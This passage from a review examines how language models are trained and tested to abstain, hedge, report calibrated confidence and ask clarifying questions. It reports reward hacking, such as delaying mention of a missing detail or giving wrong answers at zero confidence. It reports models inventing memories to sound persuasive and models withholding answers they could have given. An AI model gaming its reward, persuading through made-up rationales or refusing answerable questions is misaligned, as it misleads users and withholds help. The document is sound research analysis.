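Accuracy is 1 for correctly answering an answerable question or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Another language model finds sentence k. Suppose a model identifies in sentence 10 that a problem lacks a number, then writes 30 more sentences before abstaining. It earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375, or 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 12, it earns about 0.92.

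A model could also raise its reward by delaying any mention of the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that models generally shortened their reasoning instead.

The paper reports training three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Correct abstentions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the detailed results, though the paper's summary gives 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A simple length penalty shortened the reasoning more but lowered accuracy by 9 points. A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so a large part of the benefit may come from training on questions where abstaining counts as correct. The test questions were new but came from the same two collections as the training questions, so the results don't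 show how well the skill transfers to other kinds of missing information.

The trained models remained somewhat sensitive to stakes. When told the task was very important, they wrote an average of 354 more tokens on unanswerable questions and 134 more on answerable ones. Models trained with the plain length penalty added only 103 and 91, respectively. This test measured effort, but not whether the models became more willing to abstain when more was at stake.

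In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worry that examples of refusal teach a model to abstain only in familiar situations, so they teach it to recognize bad reasoning instead. They give the model two attempts at the same maths problem, along with the correct answer, and train it to pick the more trustworthy attempt or to label both as good or both as bad.

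Li and colleagues collected attempts at 8,556 problems from three Qwen models of different sizes. They included nearly 13,000 pairs of attempts in which a smaller model was right and a larger one wrong, so that model size would be a poor guide to quality. A much larger model judged each pair eight times, and they kept the pairs on which at least five judgements agreed. They trained their model on about 70,000 of these comparisons before ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths.

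The reinforcement learning gave no credit for abstaining, so Observation 1 still applied to it. Even so, the 14-billion-parameter model did better than one trained without the comparisons, by 2.2 points in maths and 5.6 points in abstention. The abstention score is F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained with the share of its abstentions that were justified. The comparisons covered only maths, while AbstentionBench ranges from false premises to medical cases, so this is a fairly demanding test of transfer.

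Li and colleagues' results at this size give mixed support to their claim that the standard sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning makes abstention collapse. The standard sequence lowered F1 from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt invited the model to abstain, but raised it from 54.2 to 60.8 when the prompt didn't. The comparisons may help a model notice that its reasoning is weak, but they contain no information about how much a particular user would lose from an error.

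### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Instead of training a model to abstain below a fixed threshold, a developer can train it to state how sure it is and let the user choose the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, considers what might be wrong with its answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With a equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

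reward = a − (q − a)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the model outputs a confidence of 0.6, the reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If the model outputs 0.9 instead, the reward is 0.99 or −0.81, and the average falls to 0.27.

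For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

Both parts of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove follow from this formula. The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so when the model states that chance truthfully, it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

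Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. With RLCR, doing this earns a reward of 0, less than the 0.36 for an honest attempt.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithmic score, which puts no limit on the penalty for misplaced confidence, an answer with an honest confidence of 0.6 would earn about −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, so training would favour the wrong answer.

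The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason for doubt. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new sets | Calibration error, new sets |
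|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lost almost no accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated the calibration error. It also ranked answers better on the new sets, with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.50 (chance) for the model rewarded only for right answers.

The reward improved calibration more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty did. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without that analysis had an error of 0.09 and used fewer than half as many tokens as the full version.

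An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When the RLCR model gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidences often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be right. Its percentages would fairly often mislead a user who relied on them outside the subjects it had trained on, but less often than the other models' would.

RLCR doesn't fix a confidence threshold, so a quiz app could show every answer above 20% while a hospital required 95%. But their software has to apply the threshold, because the model has learned only to report its confidence. Wang and colleagues found that models often fail to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, and RLCR's reward would not correct that.

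### Stating a different penalty each time

A model could learn to act on its confidence if its training questions carried different penalties for wrong answers. One question might require 50% confidence and the next 90%, with the threshold stated in the prompt and the reward set to match. Kalai and colleagues propose stating thresholds in tests rather than in training, but their argument applies to both. When the threshold is stated, following it is the best policy under every penalty, whereas the best level of caution would otherwise depend on a penalty the model hasn't been told.

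This training would give a model the same incentive to judge its confidence accurately as RLCR does. Suppose the threshold t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Averaged over all thresholds, its score is

∫₀^q (a − t) dt = aq − q²/2

RLCR's reward, a − (q − a)², equals 2aq − q² when a is 0 or 1. This is twice the average above, so both methods penalise misjudged confidence in the same way. But varied thresholds reward the decision itself, so the model can't get the points by reporting an accurate number and then ignoring it.

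Wei and colleagues needed three separately trained models to get three levels of caution. Training one model with varied thresholds could in principle produce all three levels. Moon's experiments suggest that small models need such training, since they hardly responded to the thresholds in their prompts. But rewarding a model for following the thresholds doesn't ensure that it will learn to compare them with its confidence. It might instead learn to abstain more whenever a prompt contains a large number.

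Users seldom state a threshold in ordinary conversation, so to learn from it, a model would need training prompts that imply the stakes, such as a teacher's plan to book a coach. The reward would include a suitable penalty that the prompt doesn't state. Someone would have to choose that penalty for every prompt, so the difficulty of agreeing on penalties would return.

### Training with a simulated listener

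All these rewards treat a hedge as an abstention, a number or nothing at all, but its wording matters to users because it affects whether they believe the answer. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), short for listener-aware finetuning, uses a second model to play the user. It draws on Grice's maxims and the Rational Speech Act framework, but lets this listener interpret wording freely instead of choosing from a fixed set of meanings.

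The speaker model, Mistral-7B, wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener, also Mistral-7B, then decided whether to accept each reply. The listener might have been able to answer some of the questions itself, so the researchers removed the answer from each reply to make it judge how reliable the speaker sounded. In a reply such as "I remember reading about it in school, so I'm confident it was December", the listener would see everything except "December".

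The researchers then compared the listener's decisions with the correct answers and ranked the outcomes:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. These are equally good.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The researchers used the resulting 14,000 or so pairs of better and worse replies for preference optimization, which rewarded the speaker for sounding sure when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. One model that had confidently named the wrong Michelle Pfeiffer film later replied, "I think it was a Batman movie. But I'm not too sure." That answer was also wrong, but a reader would be much less likely to rely on it.

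LACIE raised the AUROC of the listener's judgements by an average of 20.7 points across three base models. Training on correctness alone helped much less. The models also learned to abstain, although no training example contained an abstention. Mistral-7B's abstention rate rose from 0.8% to 25.3%, mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

The gains were smaller for models that had already been trained to chat. For the chat version of Llama 3 70B, the training raised the accuracy of the replies the listener accepted from 76% to 79%, but the share of the model's right answers that the listener accepted fell from 98% to 87%.

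The training transferred to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful replies rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% after training on correctness alone. The share of informative replies fell from 99% to 90%, partly because "I don't know" is scored as uninformative.

LACIE as tested also uses a fixed threshold, with the listener accepting any reply whose probability of acceptance exceeds it. The ranking puts accepting a wrong answer last but doesn't specify how much worse it is than rejecting a right one. If simulated listeners who were about to book a coach demanded more certainty than those who were only curious, the speaker could learn to adjust its wording to the person asking. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't try this, though they say the best ranking would differ between applications.

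### Learning to ask from what happens next

None of these methods is a good way to teach a model to ask clarifying questions, because they all score a single response, and a question is useful only after the user answers it. TruthRL counts a question as an abstention at best, and SURE gives the same credit for asking about a missing number as for saying "I don't know".

In the example of the two museums, asking and then answering was worth more than a plain answer at L = 1, but all of the gain came from the answer after the question. If the reward covers only the first turn, the model receives just the 0.45 penalty for asking and learns never to ask. Asking becomes the better choice when the reward is based on the finished conversation.

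Human raters can create the same problem when they compare single replies. Suppose 70% of raters, and 70% of users, have the larger museum in mind. Those raters will probably prefer a reply that gives the larger museum's opening hours to one that asks which museum they mean, because the first answers their question at once. Training then favours guessing, and the other 30% of users get the wrong opening hours.

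A reward from later turns also discourages pointless questions, which take up the user's time without improving the answer. A LACIE-trained model asked one when a user wanted to know which number one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*. It replied that it wasn't familiar with her work and asked for more information about the album. Before training, the same model had correctly answered "Upside Down".

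Training on the later turns of a conversation can probably teach a model more about context than the other approaches, since the user's next message may reveal what they wanted and how much it mattered. The model could learn when to ask, when to state an assumption and when a rough answer is enough. But suitable conversations are hard to find. Real ones are slow to collect and often end without any sign of whether the answer was right. Simulated users are cheaper, but they may be unrealistically patient and always know the missing detail, so a model trained with them could learn to ask more questions than a real person would tolerate.

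### Sounding reliable instead of being reliable

The main objection to training with listeners and raters is that they can judge only how an answer looks, so a model that maximizes their approval may learn to be persuasive instead of accurate. The reward model that gave "I think" an average of −1.86 shows that the danger is real. It would have scored a confident error higher than a hedged one unless something else in the replies outweighed the difference.

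LACIE's main defence against a uniformly confident tone is that the speaker gets no reward for acceptance alone. The speaker scores lowest when the listener believes a wrong answer. Before training, the listener was about equally likely to accept right and wrong answers. Afterwards, it was much less likely to accept the wrong ones.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested whether people would respond the same way. Five annotators judged Mistral-7B's answers to 100 trivia questions before and after training, and the researchers excluded questions whose answers the annotators already knew. The annotators accepted 17 wrong answers after training, down from 32, and 30 right answers, down from 31. This is direct evidence against the objection, although it comes from five people, one small model and trivia questions with no stakes.

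The defence is incomplete because LACIE checks only the short answer, not the details around it. Untrained models often supported their answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film in the cinema. If the answer is right, such a story makes the listener more likely to accept it, and the training rewards the whole reply, including the story. After training, the model added more detail to its answers and sometimes took an authoritative tone. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The answer is correct and the confidence is justified, but the rationale gives a reader no evidence for either.

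Methods that compare answers with a key are less exposed to this problem, but they often use a language model as the judge. Kalai and colleagues note that such judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which would reward a model for padding its guesses. Wei and colleagues used three different judges to mark the same CRAG answers. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was between 35.6 and 39.7 points for TruthRL and at most 18.0 for R-Tuning, so TruthRL's advantage doesn't depend on exploiting one judge's errors.

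An answer key also exists only for questions that someone has already answered. A developer can use one to train a model on questions about birthdays and school maths, but not on whether a user should leave their job. For questions like that, the reward has to come from people or from models that imitate them. If the raters dislike "I think", the model will learn to leave it out.

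## Testing a model's judgement

A developer who trains a model to hold back needs to check whether it does so at the right times. Most popular tests can't show this because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

### What popular tests reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten tests from four influential leaderboards, which are public rankings of language models. The tests cover science, maths, programming, reasoning, following instructions and ordinary chat. Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining.

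The exception is WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real users' requests out of ten. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer that is partly wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, publishes each model's calibration error as well as its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't accept calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model could score perfectly on it, as on the Brier score, by giving wrong answers with a stated confidence of 0%, and these answers would still mislead users who ignore the stated confidence.

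The survey covers only headline tests. HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, has hundreds more, and in some of them "I don't know" can be the right answer. In one such question, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to answer who probably planted the bomb. Kalai and colleagues accept that such tests exist but argue that they have little effect while the tests that developers compete on reward guessing.

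### One model, several scores

SimpleQA's graders sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, describes an ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. Developers still often quote only the share of correct answers, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model didn't attempt.

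The table shows GPT-5's results with and without a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues published the scores for penalties of 0 and 1. The other figures are approximate because they are calculated from those scores.

| GPT-5 on SimpleQA | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 49% | 42% |
| Wrong | 44% | 14% |
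| No answer | 7% | 44% |
| Score with no penalty (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −3.47 | −0.84 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, because it removes 7 percentage points of right answers. It also removes 30 points of wrong answers, so it is worthwhile whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above 7/30, or about 0.23. A developer who set the penalty at 1 would therefore adopt it. The unchecked model is better only for users who would accept more than four extra errors to gain one more right answer.

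The F-score is a compromise that Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a guide to running the test, also lists. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy (the share of right answers among those given), which simplifies to

F = 2 × right answers / (all questions + questions answered)

The check raises GPT-5's F-score slightly, from about 0.51 to 0.54. But a model can still raise its F-score by making some rather poor guesses. Each extra answer adds 1 to the denominator, and also adds 2 to the numerator if it is right, so it raises the score on average when its chance of being right is above F/2. For GPT-5, that threshold is only about 25%.

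SimpleQA's error rates are also a poor guide to how often a model errs in ordinary use, because its creators picked questions that were difficult for GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Google later produced a revised version with fewer near-duplicates, a better balance of topics and a more accurate answer key. The answer key matters a great deal when errors carry a penalty, because a mistake in it can make a correct answer look like a hallucination.

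### Telling the model how its answers will score

A penalty applied after the test can't show whether a model adjusts to the stakes, because the model never sees it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which the question includes the scoring for correct answers, errors and abstentions. When the question leaves this out, as is usual, they call the rubric closed.

The open rubric in a prompt can create the same incentive by penalizing errors or by giving partial credit for abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −3. With 75% credit for abstaining, the scores are 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each of these and dividing by 0.25 gives the first set of scores, so in both cases the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used the credit version because they found it simpler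 to understand.

They tested open rubrics in February 2026 with the same four models and 4,326 SimpleQA questions as the consistency check. The correctness thresholds were 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At each threshold, they compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers after the consistency check. Each cell in the table gives the score without the check, then with it.

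| Model | No penalty, closed | No penalty, open | Penalty of 1, closed | Penalty of 1, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy under closed rubrics, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. Under open rubrics it raises every score at every penalty, but this main result depends partly on a change of procedure. At a penalty of 0, the prompt tells the model always to guess, so Kalai and colleagues had it pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining when they disagreed. The result at that penalty therefore shows the benefit of choosing between two answers, not of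 abstaining.

Stating the penalty also changed the models' answers when the check was not used. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models evidently used the information, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

When the prompt instead told Claude to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, which means that it had been withholding many answers it could have got right. Kalai and colleagues found that a prompt to guess reversed the ranking of two smaller OpenAI models. With the plain question, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and o4-mini only 2.6%. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come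 from guessing more often and not from better knowledge.

The study uses one set of short factual questions and one simple check, and Kalai and colleagues don't present it as a controlled comparison of the four models. There is also some doubt about which model produced the GPT-5 results, because the guide to the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead. The guide and the article give the same total cost, $2,778.56, so they probably describe the same run.

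### Checking whether a model follows the threshold

A model has behavioural calibration if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains when that chance is below it. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues reverses this in the sentence that defines the term, where the model replies "I don't know" when the probability is above the threshold. The rest of the passage makes it clear that they meant the definition given here.

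A test of behavioural calibration, like training with varied thresholds, uses the model's decision instead of a percentage it reports. The tester also doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all the ways to phrase an answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest an audit that compares accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. An invented example with 1,000 questions shows how this could work.

| Stated threshold | Questions answered | Right | Selective accuracy |
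|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 700 | 560 | 80% |
| 75% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 90% | 300 | 285 | 95% |

Selective accuracy is above the threshold in every row, which is necessary but not enough. The answers that the model drops as the threshold rises are more informative. When the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, the model drops 200 answers, of which 110 (55%) were right, so they were worth giving at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. From 75% to 90%, it drops another 200, of which 165 (82.5%) were right, which is again between the two thresholds.

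Suppose another model answers the same number of questions at each threshold but picks the ones to drop at random. Its selective accuracy stays at 80%. The answers it drops when the threshold rises from 50% to 75% are also right 80% of the time, so it should have kept them. A chart of abstention rates would look the same for both models.

The audit also has to include the questions that the model never answers. A model that answered only its 300 safest questions at every threshold would have a selective accuracy of 95%, but it would be ignoring the thresholds. To detect this, the tester can ask the unanswered questions again and tell the model to guess. If it gets 70% of them right, it should have answered them at a threshold of 50%.

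A model that passes this audit might still do badly with real users, who rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A good result with open rubrics shows that a model can follow a stated threshold, but not that it can infer one from a user's plans. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed rubrics with scores suited to each context could test whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, though they expect such scores to be hard to set.

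Sometimes the graders lack information too. In an example from the preprint, a user who means landlines asks about phones and gets an answer about mobile phones. A grader who sees only the question and answer can't tell that this is an error. To test for such cases, someone has to write down what each user wanted before the model replies.

### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. For example, Kalai and colleagues quote SimpleQA figures for two models from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on how it tested GPT-5. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Each model's figures give three possible hallucination rates, depending on the total used.

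| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Questions the model didn't get right | 33% | 99% |

The share of all questions answered wrongly shows how often someone who asks a question gets a wrong answer. The share of given answers that are wrong, which is 100% minus selective accuracy, matters most to someone who has just received an answer. The share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it can't give a right one. GPT-5-thinking-mini looks about three times as reliable as o4-mini by the first measure, but more than half the answers it gives are wrong.

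OpenAI's system card uses the first measure. The figures date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced both models. The figures also vary between runs. When Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini for the *Nature* article, it abstained on 63% of the questions instead of 52%, so an abstention rate is hard to interpret without the model's version, its settings and the date. Some developers have begun to publish scores that penalize errors. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, uses a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

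Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, uses the third measure in its test of factual knowledge. This measure divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as health, law and software engineering. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, an AI agent generated the questions from authoritative sources. The main score, the Omniscience Index, ranges from −100 to 100 and subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one.

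At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% of the remaining 61%, so Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Their scores on the Index should therefore be close to 0 and −10. Only three leading models scored above zero.

Journalists sometimes use the wrong divisor for the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news report, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those figures are incompatible under that definition, since a model that is right on 54% of questions can't be wrong in 88% of its answers. The company itself divides by only the questions the model didn't answer correctly,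 so the model was wrong on 88% of the other 46%, or about 40% of all questions. That gives an Index of about 14, close to the 13 in the same report.

Scores have risen since the launch. On a later edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with an Index of 33, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 14. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower as a result, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the published and secret questions was only 0.2 points, which suggests that models haven't gained much by memorizing the published ones.

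The hallucination rate can be misleading even with the right divisor. Later in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. The same page lists Claude Opus 5 at 60%, apparently for accuracy. A tiny model with little knowledge can get a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues note in OpenAI's summary that a model with no Māori can easily decline a question in the language, while one with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer would be. Accuracy alone is just as incomplete. A model that gets 60% of questions right could have an Index of anywhere from 20 to 60, depending on how many of the others it gets wrong rather than declines.

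Tests that contain only unanswerable questions have a similar weakness. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection-research centre Helmholtz HZI, gave 57 models 200 invented species names and awarded full points for declining to describe them. The leading models made up substantial details for less than 1% of the names, and the weakest for about 65%. But a model that declined every question about species would get a perfect score, so a test like this needs real species as well. AbstentionBench avoids the problem by including answerable questions.

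### When an "Unknown" option produces abstentions

Testers usually treat an abstention as a sign of doubt. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of a question can make a model abstain instead, in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems, each with a set of facts and a conclusion to label true or false. Then they repeated the problems with "Unknown" as a third option, although every conclusion was definitely true or false.

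When "Unknown" was added as an option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, and its accuracy on one set fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding the same option to ordinary multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by only about one point. Ling and colleagues call the effect Abstention Inflation.

Their first claim is that the extra option can trigger abstention whatever it is called. When they replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the share of problems for which the models chose that option changed by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

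Ling and colleagues' second claim is that models abstain from problems they can answer. Without the option to abstain, the models got about 66% of these problems right, compared with 50% by chance. Yet when asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always answered that the problem was unanswerable, rather than citing their own limits.

To estimate how many answers the models knew, Ling and colleagues assumed that a model either knows the answer or tosses a coin. If it knows the answers to a share α of the problems, it should get α + (1 − α)/2 of them right. Setting this equal to 66% gives an α of about 32%, which suggests that the models knew the answer in about a third of the cases where they abstained.

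Their third claim is that the model works out the right answer but replaces it with "Unknown" at a late stage. The researchers used a second model to assess the written reasoning, and adding the option had little effect on it overall. In a separate test on Olmo-3-7B, the probability of "Unknown" rose sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers. But the evidence about reasoning is weak for the problems that matter most, those on which the models abstained. The second model classified the reasoning as reaching the right conclusion in 40.6% of these and the wrong one in 37.4%. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that this is no better than an even split.

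The fourth claim is that the effect is systematic. The researchers took each problem on which a model had abstained and gave it to the model three more times. The model abstained every time on 66.1% of these problems. Models also abstained more often on harder problems. In the Gemma family, fine-tuning to follow instructions increased abstentions in the smaller models but made little difference in the larger ones.

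This is good evidence that format affects abstention, but it doesn't show that the models abstained without real doubt. A model could be about 66% sure of every answer instead of knowing a third of them and guessing the rest. It would then get 66% right when forced to choose, and "Unknown" would be a sensible choice if it wanted to be 75% sure before answering. The prompts stated no penalty, so the models couldn't tell how sure they needed to be. The 32% estimate depends on an assumption that the experiment doesn't test.

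"Unknown" is also ambiguous in these problems, because both datasets use it as the official label for a conclusion that the facts don't settle. A model that can't find a proof may choose it in that sense, in which case it has made a logical error rather than admitted ignorance. This would explain why the models said that the problems were unanswerable. The random words fit this reading too. Someone who sees "true, false or cerulean" and assumes the questioner is being cooperative will look for a purpose for the third option, and may decide that it means "neither". This is much like working out an implicature, and it is a reasonable response to an odd question.

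The abstentions did carry some information. The models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time when it was the right answer and 34.5% of the time when it was wrong. A tester should therefore keep abstentions but check them by running the same questions with and without the "Unknown" option, and by forcing an answer to those the model declined. The option's wording should also separate "The facts don't settle this" from "I can't work this out".

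### Errors by the judge

Most of these tests use a language model as a judge to sort the replies. Judges can mark long wrong answers as correct, and they can also put a reply in the wrong group. For example, "I'm not certain, but I believe it was 1851" is a hedged answer, but a judge may label it an abstention because of its opening words. If the date is wrong, it is then not counted as an error.

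Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low abstention rate. In AbstentionBench, the judge agreed with people on 88% of the replies that both had labelled. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time about both abstentions and answers, and a model really abstains on 10% of questions. The judge will correctly label 88% of those abstentions and wrongly label 12% of the answers as abstentions, so the measured rate is

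0.88 × 10% + 0.12 × 90% = 19.6%

The model will seem to abstain almost twice as often as it does. A model that really abstains half the time would still appear to do so 50% of the time, because the two kinds of mistake would cancel out. The measured difference between the two models would therefore be smaller than the real one.

Larger penalties for wrong answers magnify these mistakes. If a judge labels 30 wrong answers out of 1,000 as abstentions, the average score rises by 0.03 with a penalty of 1 and by 0.27 with a penalty of 9. The larger error could decide which of two models looks better when the stakes are high.

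A single figure for the judge's accuracy can hide such problems. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models with questions about his own life, so that he could check their answers against a perfect source. The best judges identified known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93. This is encouraging for detecting invented facts, but the score doesn't measure how often a judge confuses a hedge with an abstention. The kind of model that Ling and colleagues used to read the written reasoning has a related problem. It tends to choose the neutral label, which stood for "Unknown" in their study. They checked 300 cases by hand.

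To check the judge's labels, the tester can have people label a sample that includes plain answers, hedged answers, clarifying questions, admissions of ignorance and refusals. The tester can then publish how often the judge confuses each pair of labels. Scoring correctness separately from the form of the reply also helps, because the judge can then mark "I believe it was 1851" as both hedged and wrong instead of having to choose one.

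### Testing one question in several contexts

A test of pragmatic competence should show whether a model changes its reply when the context calls for it, and only then. The most direct way to test this is to keep the question fixed and vary the context. For example, someone asking "When did the village's stone bridge open?" could be settling an argument or ordering a plaque. The reader could be a neighbour who can't check the answer or a historian who has the parish records. The user could add "Give me your best guess", add "Only tell me if you're sure", or give no such instruction. Two levels of stakes, two audiences and three instruction conditions make 12 versions of the question.

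A protocol based on this idea could run as follows.

1. Ask each question many times with no context, and record how often the model is right. Choose some questions it nearly always gets right and some it gets right about 60% of the time. Add questions that lack a detail and questions that nobody can answer.
2. Write the 12 versions of each question. Keep them about the same length, and make sure that none of the added details gives a clue to the answer. Include a control version with an irrelevant detail, such as the weather, in case any extra text changes the reply.
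3. Before running the model, have several people decide which replies would suit each version. Leave out versions on which they can't agree.
4. Run each version several times in a fresh conversation. If the model asks a question, give it a prepared answer and score its final reply as well.
5. Record whether each reply is a plain answer, a hedged answer, a question, an admission of ignorance or a refusal. Separately, record whether its content is right and whether the hedge is on the doubtful part.
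6. Compare the versions of each question with one another, instead of comparing overall averages.

The mix of questions matters because higher stakes shouldn't make a model more cautious about everything. These are roughly the changes to look for when the user hasn't asked for a guess.

| Question | Suitable reply at low stakes | Suitable reply at high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| The model is nearly always right | Plain answer | Plain answer |
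| The model is right about 60% of the time | Plain answer or brief hedge | Clear hedge and a way to check |
| A detail is missing | Answer with a stated assumption | Question about the detail |
| Nobody can answer it | Explanation that nobody knows | The same explanation |

Suppose two models are each tested on 100 doubtful questions, and both give plain answers to 80 when the stakes are low and 30 when they are high. On another 100 questions, which both models nearly always get right, the first model's plain answers fall from 98 to 95 as the stakes rise, while the second's fall from 98 to 45. Both become more cautious about the doubtful questions, but only the first shows judgement. The second reacts to serious-sounding words and hedges dozens of answers that need no hedge.

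Comparing versions of the same question also makes small changes easier to detect, because its difficulty stays the same. If a model is more cautious on 30 questions when the stakes are raised and less cautious on 10, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about twice in a thousand tests. Averaging over different questions at each level of stakes might not reveal the change.

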